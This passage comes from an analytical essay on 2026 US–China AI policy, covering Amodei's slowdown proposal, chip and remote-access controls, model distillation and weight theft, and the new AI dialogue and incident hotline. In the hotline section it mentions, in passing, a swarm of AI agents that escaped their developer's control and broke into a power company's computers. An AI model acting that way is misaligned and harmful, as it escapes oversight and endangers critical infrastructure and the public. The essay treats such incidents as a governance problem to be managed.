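If losing them halved Chinese progress, the rule alone would produce the second case in the table, and American companies could run at half speed for a year without losing any of their lead. The effect may be much smaller, because the rule requires licences rather than banning the trade and covers only "significant" amounts of computing power.

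However, the rule was not part of a slowdown. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it. The bureau said it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. It cited national security and did not mention giving American developers more time for safety.

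By late November the US government had tightened the restrictions on China, while the limits on American companies were still voluntary. This is close to what Hu Xijin had warned of in September, when he asked what Washington might do with Amodei's plan. If American companies stay at full speed and Chinese ones fall to half, a seven-month lead grows to 13 months within a year, without any extra time for safety. Amodei did not ask for that combination, but he had asked for action on remote access, and his support for it was not conditional on an American slowdown.

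### Would slower American models slow China too?

The table treats the two speeds as independent, which is probably wrong. Chinese companies learn from American models, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to learn from. The AI Futures Project says they could have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms and models to steal.

The group estimates the lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. This implies that China would progress at a third to two-thirds of its present speed once it had nothing new to copy. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. A Chinese laboratory working alone would then move at roughly half the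 American speed, which is consistent with the group's estimate. Both estimates are rough, but if China were not copying a good deal, it would be hard to explain why it stays so close.

This weakens the "gift to China" complaint, because the American lead would shrink more slowly than the critics suppose. With a seven-month lead, the AI Futures estimate implies that China would run at about 0.58 of its normal speed during a complete American halt. If halving the US speed had half as much effect, China would run at about 0.79, and the American lead would fall to 3.5 months after a year, instead of the 1 month that would remain if China kept its full speed. Amodei's rule may be too strict for the same reason, since a complete halt could last about a year, not seven months, before China caught up.

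It also makes some of his restrictions less necessary, because slowing down at home would achieve part of the same result. The two effects overlap. If the United States stopped all distillation and theft, Chinese companies would be slower, but they would no longer depend on American progress, so an American slowdown would do little to slow them further.

*America First*, a newsletter essay, makes a similar argument about open models outside the United States and admits that it is speculation. It adds that American companies could delay public releases while slowing their internal work much less. That would preserve their lead by giving competitors less to copy. But it would do little about Amodei's main fear, models that help build their successors, because that work happens inside the company before release. A slowdown in public releases alone would look much more like the market protection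 that the Global Times alleged.

Theft could upset all these calculations, because anyone who stole the weights of the best American model would wipe out most of the lead overnight, however fast either country had been moving. Parrack thinks American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, so he calls a lead without better security "functionally illusory". Slowing down would give the laboratories time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that slowed down while it did this might end up further ahead than one that raced and had its model weights stolen.

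Parrack also doubts that racing speeds up development as much as it seems to. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the United States might lose less time to a formal slowdown than expected. He wrote to show that the country could withstand a slowdown, and he assumed that slowing down was good for safety.

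### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Restrictions can encourage a country to make what it can no longer buy. Huawei developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, after the United States restricted its use of Android in 2019. In 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older machines to make more advanced chips than experts had thought those machines could produce. Harithas gives both examples and says Huawei plans to remove American components from its whole chip supply chain. If China succeeds, chip controls will lose most of their power to slow it.

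Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used this argument in February to defend looser controls. It said that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. Its example was GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips and had coding abilities similar to those of American models. But its case for looser controls also rested on the belief that AI progress had plateaued. That part no longer holds, because progress has since become much faster.

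Selling chips to China might not stop it from developing its own. Astral Codex Ten expects China to buy chips and develop its own, because its leaders do not want to depend on a foreign power for something so important. The Brookings article contains some evidence for this. After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing approved only some imports and attached conditions meant to protect its drive for self-reliance. Chinese chipmakers were still far behind in any case. Anthropic's May paper, as Tokenfeed reports it, expected Huawei's total computing capacity to be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it had a reason to choose figures that make controls look effective.

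Whether the controls are worth this risk depends mostly on when AI becomes dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If Amodei is right that the next three to five years matter most, the controls may be worthwhile even if they shorten that schedule by a few years. If the dangerous period comes later, the United States could have much less influence over China by then, because a country that makes its own advanced chips would lose little from a ban and have little reason to bargain for its removal.

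## Was China shut out of AI safety talks?

The Chinese commentary of 13 September accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The charge of exclusion fits American chip policy much better than it fits the safety talks. The American and Chinese governments were already planning talks on AI when his essay appeared, and two weeks later they agreed to hold them regularly. In November the American government tightened the rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies, which reduced China's access to computing power.

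### Talks planned before the essay

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September (*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Five days before Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, reprinted by Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Amodei was therefore not responsible for the talks.

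He might still have influenced what the two sides discussed. On 14 September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to put pacing on the agenda, agree on how to define urgent safety concerns, and share AI research. Neither government mentioned pacing when it announced the results.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese side's account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the wider economic consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

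According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators thought Washington needed the talks more than Beijing did, and said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. That may be wishful, but it is the opposite of the Global Times claim, because it describes Washington as seeking talks with China rather than trying to keep China out of them.

### What each government announced

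Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he said that both countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times, in *'Under human control'* (2026), took Trump's post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails and Xi's remark as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

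Both governments then published lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
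| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Hotline | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

The two accounts differ only on the name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the Chinese ministry kept using "AI" despite the agreement the White House announced. The ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

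Neither government promised to limit or slow the development of AI. The Associated Press said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, carried by ABC News, 2026). But Beijing publicized the result. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express (*Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). The Express Tribune ran the headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

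### How the hotline could work

If a swarm of American agents, like OpenAI's in July, broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Over a working hotline, Washington could tell them within hours that the agents had escaped their developer's control. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share a vulnerability. He said they would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

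*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that after the summit, still nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The channel would also depend on AI companies. In the example, Washington could explain the attack only if the developer had noticed it and told the government. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, says the proposal lacks a key element, private-sector involvement.

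Earlier hotlines between the US and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing an accident. A hotline may not help when a government suspects an attack, because that government may prefer not to answer.

A hotline also would not give either country's developers more time to prevent an AI from escaping human control, the danger that worries Amodei most. It could stop such an AI from starting a war between the two countries. Harjani expected that "little will change" in the competition itself.

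### What has happened since September

Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would be a step towards Amodei's global stage, because countries would need some agreement on how to test a model before they could verify a slowdown.

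Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes him applying the agreement to "any military decisions" at one point in the interview and only to "major" military action at another. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one.

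The Chinese account does not settle which version is right. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentioned a November session of the dialogue in its account of the meeting.

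On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on remote access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. Bessent defended the restrictions but said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence and had ordered few. Beijing had not broken off contact over the rule. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

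Washington's approach so far roughly matches what Amodei recommended for China, which was to hold talks and tighten chip controls at the same time. His bet that the controls will make Beijing more willing to accept limits is still untested, because Washington has not proposed any limits on development.

### China's proposals

China had made its own proposals for governing AI well before September 2026. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for the United Nations to take a leading role. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

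In July 2026 China combined the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. The Global Times, in its news report of 14 September, called the gathering a "milestone event" for the "sound, safe, and orderly advancement" of AI. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. The meeting and these partnerships show that China takes part in global AI governance.

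Chinese leaders say much the same thing each time they address loss of control. The phrase "under human control" was in the 2023 initiative, and Xi used it in Washington and Shenzhen. The foreign ministry also took the danger seriously in its September answers. But a promise of human control is easy to make, since every developer intends to control its models. In these statements, Chinese officials neither set a level of risk at which a company must stop nor ask anyone to slow down. Xi and Amodei therefore agree that AI might escape human control, but Xi has not endorsed Amodei's remedy.

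The 2023 initiative also helps explain the Global Times accusation. It treats fair access to technology as part of good governance, so a Chinese reader could regard chip controls as exclusion even while Chinese officials attend every meeting. Amodei does want to exclude China in that sense, but this does not mean that he wants to keep China out of discussions about safety.

### Global rules without Washington or Beijing

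The US government did more than Anthropic to keep global rules off the agenda. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

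Smaller groups went ahead without either country. On 9 November six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

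This was the closest thing yet to the coordination among democracies that Amodei wanted before a deal with China. But the United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, so China's absence is weak evidence that it was shut out. China also missed little, because the text contained few firm commitments.

The United Nations would be a more natural forum for rules that include China. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Beijing says it wants the UN to take the lead, but it has yet to show that it would let independent inspectors into Chinese laboratories, which any serious oversight would require. Because the Trump administration opposes any global regulation, Beijing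 can support the idea for now without having its willingness to accept inspections tested.

### Does calling China a "grave danger" make a deal less likely?

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He accepted that Amodei might be right about the threat and about export controls, but complained that Amodei emphasised them too much for someone who also wanted a partnership.

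Falcucci said a study had found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. He did not name the study, so readers cannot check how large the effect was or what the participants read. He acknowledged that it concerned the public, not the leaders who make decisions. It is therefore more relevant to whether Western voters would accept a deal with Beijing than to whether Beijing would negotiate one. That could still matter to Amodei, whose plan depends on American politicians defending such a deal.

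Insulting a rival does not always prevent a later agreement. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. His tone had softened by then, so the example does not prove that the insult was harmless. Falcucci himself recommends the American–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s as a model because they started from what both sides stood to lose. The two superpowers deeply distrusted each other during those talks.

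The events of September support the same conclusion. When American agencies made their distillation accusation on 8 September, they said the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. This was a more serious provocation than an essay by a company's chief executive, yet He Lifeng met Bessent twelve days later. In November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the interview where he announced the military understanding.

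But Beijing gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline. A verified slowdown would require it to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres, and hostile language could matter more when China has that much to lose. The Soviet Union also negotiated as a rough military equal, while Amodei wants the United States to negotiate from a growing lead.

That lead is probably a bigger obstacle than Amodei's choice of words, and Chinese officials would probably have objected almost as much if he had deleted "grave danger" but kept the chip ban. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that Beijing's main complaint is the "zero sum" American wish to widen the gap. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) that Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for cooperation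 while restricting the computing power it would need.

### What Anthropic is responsible for

Anthropic does not conduct American diplomacy. It did not arrange the dialogue or negotiate the hotline, although Amodei later praised both. It also did not write the November chip rule, though its requests may have helped persuade officials.

Anthropic is responsible for Amodei's proposal that democracies agree on standards first and bring in China afterwards, and for saying openly in its May paper that democracies should write the rules. If Washington had followed that sequence, China might have faced finished rules it had no part in drafting. Instead, Trump negotiated with Xi before the democracies had agreed on much, and he refused the global coordination that Amodei wanted to attempt last.
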